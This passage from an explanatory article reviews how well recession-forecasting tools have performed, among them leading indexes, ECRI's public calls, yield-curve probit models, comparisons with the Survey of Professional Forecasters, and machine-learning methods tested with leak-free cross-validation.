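| November 1973 | −4 | +1 | +3 |
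| January 1980 | −18 | −7 | −3 |
| Average | −10 | −2 | +1 |

The indexes came out a month later, so users would have had the second signal about one month before the peak on average, and the third about two months after it.

Waiting for the later signals made the warning more reliable. The first signal also appeared in 1951, 1962 and 1966, when growth slowed but no recession followed. The second appeared in two of those three slowdowns and the third in none. Apart from some single-month blips in the earlier signals, the only other false alarms came from the steel strikes of 1956 and 1959, and Zarnowitz and Moore argued that anyone would have recognised the cause at the time.

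They proposed small, reversible steps after the first signal and larger commitments only after later signals confirmed it. That makes sense if acting on a false alarm costs little at first and much more later. It also means most of the money would have gone out after the recession began. For public works, this was still much better than 19 months after the recession ended, but investors and manufacturers trying to prepare for a recession would have gained much less.

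These results rest on revised data. When Zarnowitz and Moore applied the rules to the figures as first published, which they had from late 1976, the first signal appeared falsely in eight separate months of 1977 and 1978. They then put a band of one percentage point on either side of each threshold and ignored movements within it, which removed all the false signals in those years and added almost no delay. They had designed the band after seeing the problem, so the next recession, which began after the peak of July 1981, was a fairer test. The signals came in June, August and October, and because the figures took time to be published, they gave no warning before the peak.

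They also tried the system on six other countries during the downturn of 1973–76. The signals came in the right order in all six, but in Japan the last signal of recovery came about four years late. The threshold there was Japan's earlier growth rate of 7.8 percent a year. Growth slowed for good after the oil crisis of 1973, and the coincident index did not reach the threshold again until 1979. Any rule with a fixed growth threshold can fail in this way when the trend changes.

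### The test on real-time data

Zarnowitz and Moore's false signals in 1977 and 1978 hinted at a wider problem. Earlier studies had mostly tested the composite leading index after years of revision. *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991) instead made each month's forecast using only the version of the index available at the time, and found "a substantial deterioration of forecasting performance". The index helped to predict industrial production only in its revised form.

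Ordinary data revisions may explain why the revised index appears to predict recessions better than the index published at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch thought it more likely that the difference came from repeated changes to the index's components. If an indicator fails to fall before a recession, the index's compilers can replace it with one that did fall and recalculate the whole history. The revised index then appears to have predicted a recession that the published index missed.

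McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) defended the index in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. Both worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index. They forecast growth in the coincident index one, three and six months ahead, first from its own past values and then with the leading index added. They tested 36 versions of the forecasting equation and also tried holding the list of components fixed. The table shows the average reduction in mean squared error from adding the leading index.

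| Components and period | Reduction with revised data | Reduction with real-time data | Equations not improved in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, 1968–88 | 37% | 8% | 7 of 36 |
| As published, 1989–2002 | 20% | 10% | 2 of 36 |
| 1989 list, 1989–96 | 27% | 16% | 2 of 36 |
| 1996 list, 1989–96 | 21% | 17% | 4 of 36 |
| 1989 list, 1989–2002 | 14% | −2% | 18 of 36 |
| 1996 list, 1989–2002 | 15% | 12% | 6 of 36 |

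The first row covers the years that Diebold and Rudebusch studied, and it largely supports their findings. About four-fifths of the leading index's apparent value disappears in real time. The index still reduces the squared error by 8 percent, or the RMSE by about 4 percent. The test was somewhat unfair to the leading index, because the benchmark used revised figures for the coincident index that nobody had at the time. Even so, a user would have trouble noticing a gain this small.

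The evidence on whether the index's keepers chose its components with hindsight is mixed. McGuckin and Ozyildirim say that most changes were made because better or more timely statistics became available. Four of the ten components on the 1996 list go back in some form to 1938. The 1996 list also fitted earlier years slightly worse than the old one on revised data, which we would not expect if the Conference Board had picked it for its fit. But McGuckin and Ozyildirim acknowledge that the 1996 change removed two false signals from the index's history. And in 2012 the Conference Board recommended a new list partly because of how well it performed before and during the 2007–09 recession.

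In the last two rows, the 1989 list improved forecasts up to 1996 but gave no gain over the whole period to 2002, so it must have made forecasts worse after 1996. McGuckin and Ozyildirim take this as evidence that the change of list was justified, and it probably was. But it also shows that a good list can stop working within a few years, and someone using the current one has no way of knowing whether it already has.

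McGuckin and Ozyildirim could reproduce Diebold and Rudebusch's negative result, and concluded that the disagreement came from the forecasting equations. Diebold and Rudebusch had predicted the level of industrial production and its monthly changes, while McGuckin and Ozyildirim predicted growth over several months in a broader measure, the coincident index. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) compared a range of methods and found the reverse for both measures. The leading indicators did help to predict industrial production in real time, but for the coincident index they were not significantly more accurate than a simple autoregression. Because the results depend so much on the method and the target, the leading index's real-time value for forecasting growth is probably positive but small.

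Part of the index's weakness came from an avoidable delay. It used to be published only once all ten components were available, so the early March release covered January, even though February's share prices and interest rates were already known. Since 2001 the Conference Board has published February's index in the third week of March, estimating the three missing components from their recent values. McGuckin and colleagues found that the newer version forecast better than the old because the fresher data more than made up for the errors in the estimates.

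However, all these studies score growth forecasts for every month, and most months are far from a recession. McGuckin and Ozyildirim themselves say the index needs improvement near turning points.

### Stock and Watson's index and the 1990 recession

In the late 1980s James Stock and Mark Watson tried to give leading indicators a firmer statistical basis. They built an experimental leading index that forecast growth in their own coincident index, and a related model that estimated the probability that the economy would be in recession at a future date. These probabilities addressed part of Koopmans's complaint, because they are easier to score than a rule of thumb about three falls.

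The 1990 recession was the index's first real test. Stock and Watson report in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* that the index did well until that summer. In June 1990 it forecast that activity would fall at an annual rate of 0.4 percent over the next three months, and the actual rate was 0.8 percent. But it failed to predict the sharp falls in activity in October and November, which made the episode a recession instead of a pause.

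Stock and Watson traced much of the error to the index's reliance on financial variables such as interest rates. These had worked in earlier recessions, when the Fed had raised rates sharply. Monetary policy was not especially tight in 1990, and after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August the economy faced the threat of war and lost oil supplies.

They then checked whether any of 45 other indicators would have predicted the 1990 recession. Almost all had missed it too. The few that had predicted it had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, so forecasters would have had no good reason to rely on them in 1990. This is strong evidence against the idea that forecasters missed the recession simply because they watched the wrong series.

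### Did indicators do better in 2001 and 2008?

The leading index did better in 2001, when it also outperformed most forecasters. McGuckin and Ozyildirim cite Andrew Filardo, who tested recession models on that episode and found that common rules for reading the index worked even on real-time data.

In *Predicting U.S. Business Cycle Turning Points Using Real-Time Diffusion Indexes*, Stekler and Zhao measured how many of a large set of economic series were rising, using the data available at the time. They conclude that someone using these diffusion indexes with good judgement would have predicted the 2008 recession "or at least identified" it in real time. The difference between predicting and identifying matters here because the economists in the *Wall Street Journal* panel had also recognised the recession by March 2008.

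### The Economic Cycle Research Institute

In 1996 Moore founded the Economic Cycle Research Institute (ECRI) in New York with Lakshman Achuthan and Anirvan Banerji. ECRI sells forecasts based on its own leading indexes, including a weekly one, and announces publicly when it expects a recession. In 2005 *The Economist* wrote that ECRI was perhaps the only organisation to have warned of each of the last three recessions in advance, and that it had never raised a false alarm.

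Its best-known public calls since 2001 are these:

| Date | Call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | A recession | The economy peaked that month |
| March 2008 | The economy is "unambiguously" in recession | It had peaked in December 2007 |
| April 2009 | The recession will probably end by the close of summer | It ended in June |
| September 2011 | A recession | None came |
| March 2020 | A recession is "increasingly unavoidable" | The economy had peaked in February |

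ECRI's 2001 recession call was impressive because most forecasters still expected growth, and the NBER did not announce the recession until eight months later. Its 2008 call was less impressive. In January of that year, a month after the peak, ECRI still thought that prompt action by policymakers might prevent a recession, and its definite call came no sooner than the *Wall Street Journal* panel's. By the time it called the 2020 recession, the pandemic closures had already begun.

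In September 2011, ECRI was very confident that a recession was coming. Growth did slow sharply, and ECRI later pointed out that revised data showed even weaker growth, but the NBER never declared a recession. The expansion lasted until February 2020, so a firm that cut back in response to the forecast would have done so more than eight years too early.

ECRI's record is hard to judge because it has made few public calls and its indexes are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rebuild them and test them on real-time data. Of the four recession calls in the table, one was false, two came after the peak, and one, in March 2001, came at the peak.

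## Does the yield curve predict recessions better than economists do?

The yield spread, a long-term interest rate minus a short-term one, is easier to judge than leading indexes because anyone can look it up the same day and it isn't revised later. A formula based on the spread alone has predicted falls in GDP a year ahead better than the SPF panel's average forecast, but the panel has been much better for the current quarter and the next one. The spread's advantage a year ahead is small and is based on only a few recessions.

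### Why interest rates might carry news about recessions

The yield curve plots interest rates on government bonds against the time until the government repays them. The curve normally slopes upward (Estrella and Trubin, *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*) because lenders usually want a higher rate for a longer loan. In an inversion, short-term rates rise above long-term ones. Most studies measure the slope as the ten-year Treasury yield minus the three-month yield.

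A long-term yield has two parts. One is the average short-term rate that investors expect over the life of the bond. The other is the term premium, the extra return they want for holding a long bond, whose price can fall before it matures. For a two-year bond:

two-year yield = ½ × (this year's short rate + next year's expected short rate) + term premium

Subtracting this year's short rate gives the spread:

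spread = ½ × (next year's expected short rate − this year's short rate) + term premium

Suppose the short rate is 5 percent, investors expect it to be 3 percent next year, and the term premium is 0.25 points. The two-year yield is then 4.25 percent and the spread is −0.75 points. When the premium is positive, the curve inverts only if investors expect short rates to fall enough to outweigh it. They might expect this because they foresee a recession, when the Federal Reserve usually cuts rates. But the curve would look the same if they expected inflation to fall without a recession.

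On this account an inversion does not cause anything. It only reveals what investors expect. Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, a review of the research, describes a model by Michael Feroli that makes the point formally. In the model, the central bank follows a Taylor rule, which means that it raises its interest rate when inflation is above target or output is above the economy's capacity, and lowers it in the opposite cases. If there is no term premium, inflation is on target and the short rate starts at its normal level, the two-year spread is:

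spread = ½ × (1 − ρ) × γ × expected output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds capacity. γ measures how strongly the bank responds to the gap, and ρ measures how slowly it adjusts. If γ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, an expected gap of −2 percent produces a spread of −0.5 points. A bank that responded half as strongly would produce a spread of only −0.25 points before the same slump. The same inversion can therefore signal slumps of different sizes under different central bankers, even though the spread has no effect on output in this model.

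Monetary policy can also cause the recession. When the Fed raises short-term rates sharply, long-term rates usually rise by less because investors expect the increase to be temporary. Higher borrowing costs then slow the economy. In that case, the inversion is only a symptom of the rate increases that cause the recession.

The main argument that an inversion itself does harm is that banks borrow from depositors at short-term rates and lend at long-term ones, so a flatter curve reduces their profit on new loans and they lend less. Adrian, Estrella and Shin found evidence for this in 2019. But Baumeister and Benati studied periods when short rates were near zero and central banks pushed long rates down by buying bonds. The spread narrowed, and growth rose in both the United States and Britain. A narrower spread is therefore not always harmful, and its effect depends on whether short rates rose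 or long rates fell.

The Fed cannot be the whole explanation either. Bordo and Haubrich found that the spread helped predict American output between 1875 and 1913, when the country had no central bank.

A low term premium can invert the yield curve even when investors expect only small rate cuts, so economists have tried to remove its effect. Haubrich reviews about a dozen attempts, which reached conflicting results. Ang, Piazzesi and Wei found that all the predictive power comes from expected rates and the premium only adds noise, while Favero and colleagues found that the premium helps. Bauer and Mertens found that separating the two did not improve recession forecasts. Nobody can observe the premium directly, so each study's results depend on how it estimates the premium.

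### From a spread to a probability

The usual way to turn the spread into a recession forecast is a probit, a regression whose result is always a probability:

P(recession) = N(a + b × spread)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. It turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. The coefficient b is negative because a lower spread means a higher risk of recession.

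The New York Fed (2025) publishes a model of this kind that gives the probability that the economy will be in recession twelve months later. The bank estimated a = −0.5333 and b = −0.6330 from data for 1959 to 2009.

| Spread, in points | a + b × spread | Probability of recession |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1.80 | 3.6% |
| +1 | −1.17 | 12.2% |
| 0 | −0.53 | 29.7% |
| −1 | +0.10 | 54.0% |

The probability of recession doesn't jump when the spread reaches zero. The economy has been in recession about 14 percent of the time since 1945, so a flat curve roughly doubles the usual risk, but a recession is still less likely than not. The probability reaches 50 percent only when the spread falls to −0.84 points, so the trader in the earlier example would wait until then to act. The central bank, with its threshold of about 9 percent, would act once the spread fell below about 1.3 points, while the curve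 still sloped upward.

The definition of the event also affects the probability. The Federal Reserve (2018) estimated a probit model for a recession at any point in the next four quarters, and the fitted probability rose above 60 percent before each of the six most recent recessions. These figures are high partly because a recession is more likely at some point in a year than in a particular month.

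These estimates also have wide margins of error, because there are few recessions on record from which to estimate a probit. Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov, two Fed economists, measured the uncertainty by reshuffling past yields into 999 alternative histories and re-estimating the probit on each. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), they put the chance of a recession starting within a year at 51 percent in April 2025. The middle 68 percent of their estimates ran from 39 to 64 percent.

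### Inversions and recessions since the 1960s

The table lists the main inversions up to 2019, using the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield. The first three rows come from Anderson's *Yield Curve Inversions and Cyclical Peaks* (2006), and the leads for 1990, 2001 and 2007 come from Econbrowser's *14 Months, 8 Months, 16 Months* (2018). The rows for 1978 and 1980 use monthly average yields, and the last row uses the date in the Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth*.

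| Inversion began | Next peak | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| September 1966 | December 1969 | 39 (false alarm) |
| December 1968 | December 1969 | 12 |
| June 1973 | November 1973 | 5 |
| November 1978 | January 1980 | 14 |
| October 1980 | July 1981 | 9 |
| May 1989 | July 1990 | 14 |
| July 2000 | March 2001 | 8 |
| August 2006 | December 2007 | 16 |
| May 2019 | February 2020 | 9 |

An inversion came before each of the eight recessions, by 11 months on average. The leading index had about the same average lead, but users of the spread don't have to wait for publication. The leads ranged from five to 16 months, however, so an inversion gives little idea of when a recession will start. Some leads also depend on which inversion is counted. The curve inverted for three months from December 1968, again in April 1969, and then for nine months from June. Anderson counts from June, which halves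 the lead to six months.

The 1966 inversion lasted six months and reached −0.49 points. Growth slowed, but the NBER found no recession. Haubrich notes that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz counted one in their history of money. The curve also inverted for one month, January 1966.

The record looks less perfect with other dates or other yields. Anderson lists no inversion before the peaks of 1953, 1957 and 1960. The 1989 inversion was so slight that it disappears under some ways of averaging the yields, and Chinn says in the Econbrowser post that this spread did not invert before the 1990 recession. Crump and Gospodinov use the ten-year yield minus the one-year yield, which fell below zero before every recession since the 1950s. An analyst who can choose among several spreads after the event will usually find one that inverted before every recession.

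Only part of this record consists of forecasts made at the time. Some people did read the curve correctly. In 1978, for example, an economist named Butler noticed the inversion and suggested that investors were expecting a mild recession to begin in mid-1979, about half a year before one actually did. But the modern research was founded by two later papers, one by Campbell Harvey in 1988 and one by Arturo Estrella and Gikas Hardouvelis in 1991. Only the last three recessions in the table followed inversions that began after both were published.

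One of those three was the 2020 recession. Bond traders in May 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic that caused it. The expansion was by then almost ten years old, and some other shock might have ended it, but that can't be tested. The inversion was also shallow. The spread's lowest monthly average was about −0.36 points, in August 2019, which the New York Fed's formula converts to a 38 percent chance of recession a year later. The Boston Fed's *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve* argues that even this overstated the risk, because the Fed's interest rate was low compared with the neutral rate, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The 2020 recession is better treated as a coincidence than as a success for the spread.

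Forecasters cannot get earlier warning of a recession by predicting the inversion itself. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Can Yield Curve Inversions Be Predicted?* (2018), professional forecasters did not foresee the start of the inversions that preceded the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008. Each time, they underestimated how far short-term rates would rise.

### The spread against the SPF

Economists compared the yield spread with surveys of forecasters from the beginning. Haubrich reports that Estrella and Hardouvelis found the spread better than the NBER-ASA survey at forecasting real GNP two and three quarters ahead, though combining the two worked best.

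Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams, then at the San Francisco Fed, ran the best-known comparison in *Forecasting Recessions* (2009). Like the panel, they estimated the probability that real GDP would fall in a given quarter. For each survey from 1968 to 2007, they estimated a probit model from the data available at the time and used a yield spread that panellists could have known. They compared the model's probabilities with the panel's average probabilities for the current quarter and the next four. The table gives the mean absolute errors of both sets of probabilities.

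| Quarter forecast | SPF panel | Yield-spread probit |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.168 | 0.206 |
| Four ahead | 0.258 | 0.206 |

The panel of economists was nominally more accurate for the current quarter. Four quarters ahead, the yield-curve probit model's error was a fifth smaller than the panel's, and the model was still more accurate when Rudebusch and Williams looked only at forecasts made after 1987.

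Forecasters can lower their mean absolute error by understating small risks, though. GDP fell in roughly 13 percent of these quarters, so a constant forecast of zero would have scored about 0.13 and beaten both. *The Yield Spread Puzzle and the Information Content of SPF Forecasts* (Lahiri, Monokroussos and Zhao, 2012) repeated the comparison for 1982 to 2011 with Brier scores, which avoid this problem, and with Peirce's score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

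| Quarter forecast | Brier, SPF | Brier, spread | Peirce, SPF | Peirce, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| One ahead | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Two ahead | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Three ahead | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Four ahead | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The panel was far better for the current quarter and the next, and the spread was better from three quarters ahead. Lahiri and colleagues found the differences at three and four quarters statistically significant, though only at the lenient 10 percent level. The spread did better at long range mainly because the panel had no skill there. The spread's Peirce score of 0.11 is still low, and people relying on it would have had many missed declines or false alarms.

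*Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* (Coe and Vahey, 2025) extended Rudebusch and Williams's test to the end of 2023. By then, an inversion had begun that was not followed by a recession. The spread still did relatively well at the panel's longer horizons, as did a measure of financial conditions.

### Why don't forecasters make more use of it?

Rudebusch and Williams called their result a puzzle because the panellists could see the yield spread and every other published statistic. The panellists should therefore have done at least as well as a formula that used only the spread.

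Economists may have predicted recessions less well than the yield curve in the 1970s because they had not yet learned how useful the spread was. That explains much less of their record after 1987, when journals were publishing the research and the financial press was writing about inversions. The evidence from this later period is limited, however, because the United States had only two recessions between 1987 and the end of Rudebusch and Williams's data.

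Another possibility is that forecasters knew something that made the spread redundant. Lahiri and colleagues tested this by condensing nearly 200 economic series into two summary measures and adding them to a probit model with the spread and the panel's forecasts. The summary measures helped only with the current quarter. The spread still added information two to four quarters ahead, so the panellists had not already taken account of it. In a separate test, the spread explained about 20 percent of the variation in the panel's average forecast for two quarters ahead, but only 1 percent for four quarters ahead.

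Lahiri and colleagues suggest that some panellists do use the spread, even though the average forecast doesn't show it. They picked the ten most accurate panellists in each quarter and found that the spread and the summary measures explained 38 percent of the variation in this group's forecasts four quarters ahead. But they chose the ten after seeing the outcome, so the group consisted of those who had given the highest probabilities of a decline when GDP fell and the lowest when it rose. The average forecast of such a group will follow the outcome, and so will correlate with anything that predicts it, even if nobody in the group looked at the spread. Zarnowitz and Braun had found that a panellist's rank changed almost at random from one survey to the next, which is another reason to doubt that these were the same skilled people each time.

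The best-supported explanation is that forecasters doubted, with reason, that the relationship would last. In 1989 Harvey's own model did not predict a recession for 1990, despite the inversion. When Stock and Watson's index failed in 1990, they partly blamed financial variables, including the spread, though Estrella and Mishkin later judged that the index's other indicators were at fault. Haubrich and Dombrosky reported in 1996 that the spread had been the best predictor of growth four quarters ahead over the previous thirty years, but the worst over the last ten. In March 2006, 21 months before a recession began, Bernanke argued that the nearly flat curve did not point to a significant slowdown and was partly the result of an unusually low term premium.

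Forecasters had reason to discount the spread, but they went too far by giving it almost no weight. Most of the doubts were about its ability to predict growth, which did change over time. Estrella, Rodrigues and Schich found weak evidence of a change around 1983 in how well the spread predicted industrial production, and no evidence of a change in how well it predicted recessions.

### Attempts to improve on the spread

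In 2006 Jonathan Wright, then at the Federal Reserve Board, added the federal funds rate to the probit and got better forecasts than with the spread alone. The spread-only probit doesn't distinguish between an inversion that occurs because the Fed has raised short-term rates to a high level, which puts borrowers under pressure, and one that occurs because long-term rates have dropped, which makes borrowing cheaper.

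Crump and Gospodinov tried a related version that adds the gap between the three-month yield and its average over the previous three years. It gave higher probabilities than the simple model around past recessions. In April 2025 it put the chance of a recession starting within a year at 75 percent, compared with the simple model's 51 percent, and no recession came. One miss proves little, because a 75 percent forecast should fail a quarter of the time. Two months later, the New York Fed's published model gave only a 28.7 percent chance that the economy would be in recession in June 2026. The models differ in the yields they use, the years of data used to fit them and the event they predict, so none of these figures is the single probability implied by the yield curve.

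Eric Engstrom and Steven Sharpe of the Federal Reserve Board proposed a measure of the yield curve that leaves out long-term bonds. Their near-term forward spread is the three-month rate that current yields imply for six quarters from now, minus today's three-month rate. If today's rate is 5 percent and the implied future rate is 3.5 percent, the spread is −1.5 points, and investors probably expect the Fed to cut rates. Engstrom and Sharpe found that their spread predicted recessions better than the gap between ten-year and two-year yields. They argue that long-term yields mostly add noise, such as changes in expected inflation many years ahead.

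Despite the apparent evidence above for investors' foresight, the near-term forward spread seems to predict recessions largely because it reflects how tight policy is now, and not because bond traders have special insight into what comes next. When the Chicago Fed split the spread into its parts, it found that recessions were more likely when the Fed's current rate was high relative to neutral and when investors expected inflation to fall. The expected change in the Fed's stance and the premium added little information.

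Other researchers have added a measure from corporate bonds called the excess bond premium. It is the part of the extra yield on company bonds that default risk does not explain, so it rises when investors become less willing to take risks. The Federal Reserve (2019) compared several probit models for a recession in the next 12 months. It scored them out of sample, on periods it had not used to estimate the coefficients. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

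| Predictors | Area | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Three summary measures of the whole yield curve | 0.59 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Long-term yield spread | 0.70 | 0.63–0.76 |
| Near-term forward spread | 0.73 | 0.67–0.79 |
| Excess bond premium | 0.78 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Long-term spread and excess bond premium | 0.88 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Near-term spread and excess bond premium | 0.88 | 0.84–0.92 |

The choice between the two spreads hardly matters, since their ranges overlap and they predict equally well once the probit includes the bond premium. Adding the premium matters much more. Using more of the yield curve made the forecasts worse, probably because the extra coefficients fitted patterns that did not recur.

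The gain from the bond premium may partly reflect hindsight. Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek introduced the measure in 2012, after a financial crisis in which the corporate bond market seized up. An out-of-sample test can estimate its coefficients from earlier data alone and still use a predictor that researchers chose knowing how the sample ended.

### Does it work in other countries?

The United States has had few recessions, so researchers have also tested the yield curve in other countries, with mixed results. Haubrich's review includes a study of eight advanced economies by Bernard and Gerlach, who found that the spread predicted recessions four to eight quarters ahead in every country except Japan, even when they added leading indicators. Moneta compared ten spreads for the euro area and found that the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield performed best.

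The yield curve predicts growth less reliably than it predicts recessions. Harvey found that it predicted growth in five of the seven largest advanced economies between 1969 and 1989, but not in Japan or Britain. Plosser and Rouwenhorst found that it worked for the United States and Germany but not for Britain, France or Canada. Near-zero interest rates can't explain Harvey's result for Japan, because his data end before Japanese rates fell that low. Economists often cite them to explain the curve's poor record there, since it can hardly invert when short-term rates have no room to fall.

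Chinn and Kucko (2014), in *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve across Countries and Time*, studied nine countries from 1970 to 2013. They found that the spread's predictive power declined in the later half of the sample, with some recovery before the 2007–09 recession. In tests on data not used to fit the models, adding the spread reduced forecast errors for industrial production in every country, but the improvement was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only in Canada.

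Chinn and Ferrara (2024) report in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables* that the spread is least useful in emerging markets. In many countries, their models explained growth much better when they added foreign yield spreads or the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments. Those results show how well the models fit past data, which is an easier test than the one Rudebusch and Williams set.

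## Do machine learning and language models do better?

The yield-curve probit, which turns the yield spread into a probability of recession, has one predictor and two coefficients. Machine-learning methods can use hundreds of predictors and find patterns that nobody specified in advance, but they have to learn from the same small set of recessions, nine in the United States since 1960. In the stricter tests, they have not reliably beaten simple methods a year ahead. Today's large language models have not yet been tested on a recession that began after their training.

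### Nine recessions, however many months

Monthly data since 1960 give about 800 observations, but the months of one recession closely resemble one another, so ten months of recession are more like one observation than ten.

Adding predictors makes this worse, because some will fit nine recessions by luck. Suppose that 500 worthless indicators each have an even chance of signaling any given recession in advance. Each has a 1 in 512 chance of signaling all nine, so about one of them should do so. Its false alarms in calm years should show that it is worthless, but a flexible method can combine it with other series in a way that removes most of those false alarms from the historical record.

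A probit gives each predictor one fixed weight. The main alternatives are looser:

- A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts months by a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the spread is below zero, and learns from a random sample of the months and predictors. The trees then vote.
- Boosted trees come one after another, and each new tree concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular versions.
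- A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each layer, and adjusts all the weights together to reduce its errors.

Puglia and Tucker (2020), in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, compare a probit with more flexible machine-learning methods, using the yield spread as the only predictor. The machine-learning estimates of the chance of a recession within a year stay below about 20 percent until the spread falls to 1 point, then rise steeply to about 85 percent at −0.5 points. The probit's estimate rises gradually over the whole range. The steep curve fits their data, in which a recession followed within a year every time the spread was below −0.5. In 2023 the spread fell well below that level, and no recession followed.

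### How cross-validation leaks

Researchers usually judge machine-learning methods by cross-validation. They shuffle the observations, split them into, say, five groups, and predict each group with a model trained on the other four. This works for unrelated cases, such as loan applications from different people.

Holding out months at random is a poor test of forecasting because neighbouring months are so similar. If March 2008 is held out, there is a 96 percent chance that February or April 2008 is in the training data, with nearly the same predictor values and the same outcome. A flexible method can then get March right by matching it to its neighbours, which does not help it predict a recession that has not started.

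Puglia and Tucker, both at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed holding out whole business cycles instead. They split the data from 1972 to 2019 into seven cycles, trained each model on the first three and tested it on the fourth. They then added the fourth to the training data, tested on the fifth, and so on to the seventh. The models predicted whether any of the next 12 months would be in recession, using 106 combinations of nine predictors, which included the spread, the leading index and the excess bond premium.

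The table gives the average share of months that each method got right. The last row follows from the NBER's dates.

| Method | Shuffled months | Later cycles only |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Neural network | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| LightGBM | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| XGBoost | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Random forest | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Support-vector machine | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Never predicting a recession | 75% | 83% |

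The probit ranked last of the six methods in the test with data leakage but first in the strict test, so machine learning's apparent advantage came from the leakage.

The probit is still not a clear winner. Puglia and Tucker looked more closely at eight combinations of predictors, and for four of them the differences between methods could easily have been luck. With one set of six predictors, the neural network beat all the other methods. The strict test also covered only three recessions, and no method did much better than never predicting one. In the first test cycle, which ended with the 1990–91 recession, the probit was right in 80 percent of months, the same share as a forecast of no recession in every month.

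Their test also put machine learning at a slight disadvantage. Unlike the probit, these methods have settings, such as how deep a tree may grow, and Puglia and Tucker chose them by shuffling the months within the training cycles. Shuffling reintroduces the leak on a smaller scale and favours settings that are too flexible.

Most of the gain over the spread alone came from adding the leading index. When Puglia and Tucker added up to 11 more predictors, mostly noise or near-copies of the others, every method became less accurate in the strict test. In the shuffled test, only the probit became much less accurate, so a researcher relying on that test would have missed the other methods' loss of accuracy.

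### Turning predictors into warning lights

Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, simplify the predictors instead of using a more complicated model. They take 122 monthly series and replace each value with 1 if the series is unusually weak by its own historical standards, and 0 otherwise. The cut-off is the same percentile for every series, based on how weak the series typically were during the recessions of 1960–89. They then weight the ones and zeros using a logistic regression, a close relative of the probit, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

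They forecast every month from 1990 to 2024, re-estimating the model each time on earlier months. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect signal scores 1 and a worthless one scores about 0.09.

| Predictors and method | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 at-risk signals, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 122 original series, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
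| The same, condensed into eight measures | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 122 original series, boosted trees | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Ten at-risk signals, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| At-risk yield spread alone | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The transformation helped a lot with forecasts three months ahead. Most of the gain came during recessions, when the boosted trees' recession probabilities were too low. In expansions, the trees' probabilities were slightly more accurate.

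The results are less impressive at longer horizons. When Billakanti and Shin resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, the boosted trees beat the at-risk model in about a third of the samples at both six and 12 months. A year ahead, the yield-spread signal alone did almost as well as all 122 signals. Ten signals did at least as well as 122 at every horizon, though the ten came from a literature whose researchers already knew which series had worked.

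The at-risk model's Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.049 at three months ahead, 0.082 at six and 0.087 at 12. About 16 percent of months between 1960 and 1989 were in recession, and forecasting that same probability every month from 1990 on would have scored 0.084. The model therefore did far better than this constant forecast at three months, about the same at six and slightly worse at 12.

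These were not real-time forecasts either. Billakanti and Shin used revised data, and they told the model whether each month had been in recession as soon as the month ended, long before the NBER would have announced it. One of the four recessions in the test period was the 2020 recession, which is a poor test of any model. They also did not compare the model with the SPF panel. This omission matters most for forecasts three months ahead, where the panel has real skill.

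### What weaker studies leave out

Many papers report much higher accuracy than this, usually because of how they test their models. Ebadi (2025) combines the yield spread with a measure of rising unemployment and reports that the resulting "E-Rule" was right in 92.7 percent of 1,000 simulated scenarios, with no false alarms. But the rule caught 927 recessions and missed 73, so all 1,000 scenarios were recessions. False alarms were therefore impossible, and a rule that always predicted recession would have scored 100 percent.

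Using revised data is a more common fault. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which is about inflation, objects that machine-learning studies of the economy often train and test their models on final figures that no forecaster had at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch showed how much difference this made to the leading index, and a flexible model can use the revised data in more ways.

Readers can check most papers in this field by asking how many recessions the test period included, whether all the training data came before that period, and whether a constant forecast would have done as well.

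### Three ways to forecast with a language model

Language models could get around the shortage of recessions to learn from, because they are trained on text about the economy in many countries and periods as well as on statistics. Economists have tried using them to forecast in three ways.

One way to forecast with a language model is to simulate a survey. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) has a language model play synthetic personas and collects macroeconomic forecasts from them. Such a panel costs far less than a real one, but its members all share a single model's training, so averaging their forecasts probably cancels fewer errors than it does in a human panel.

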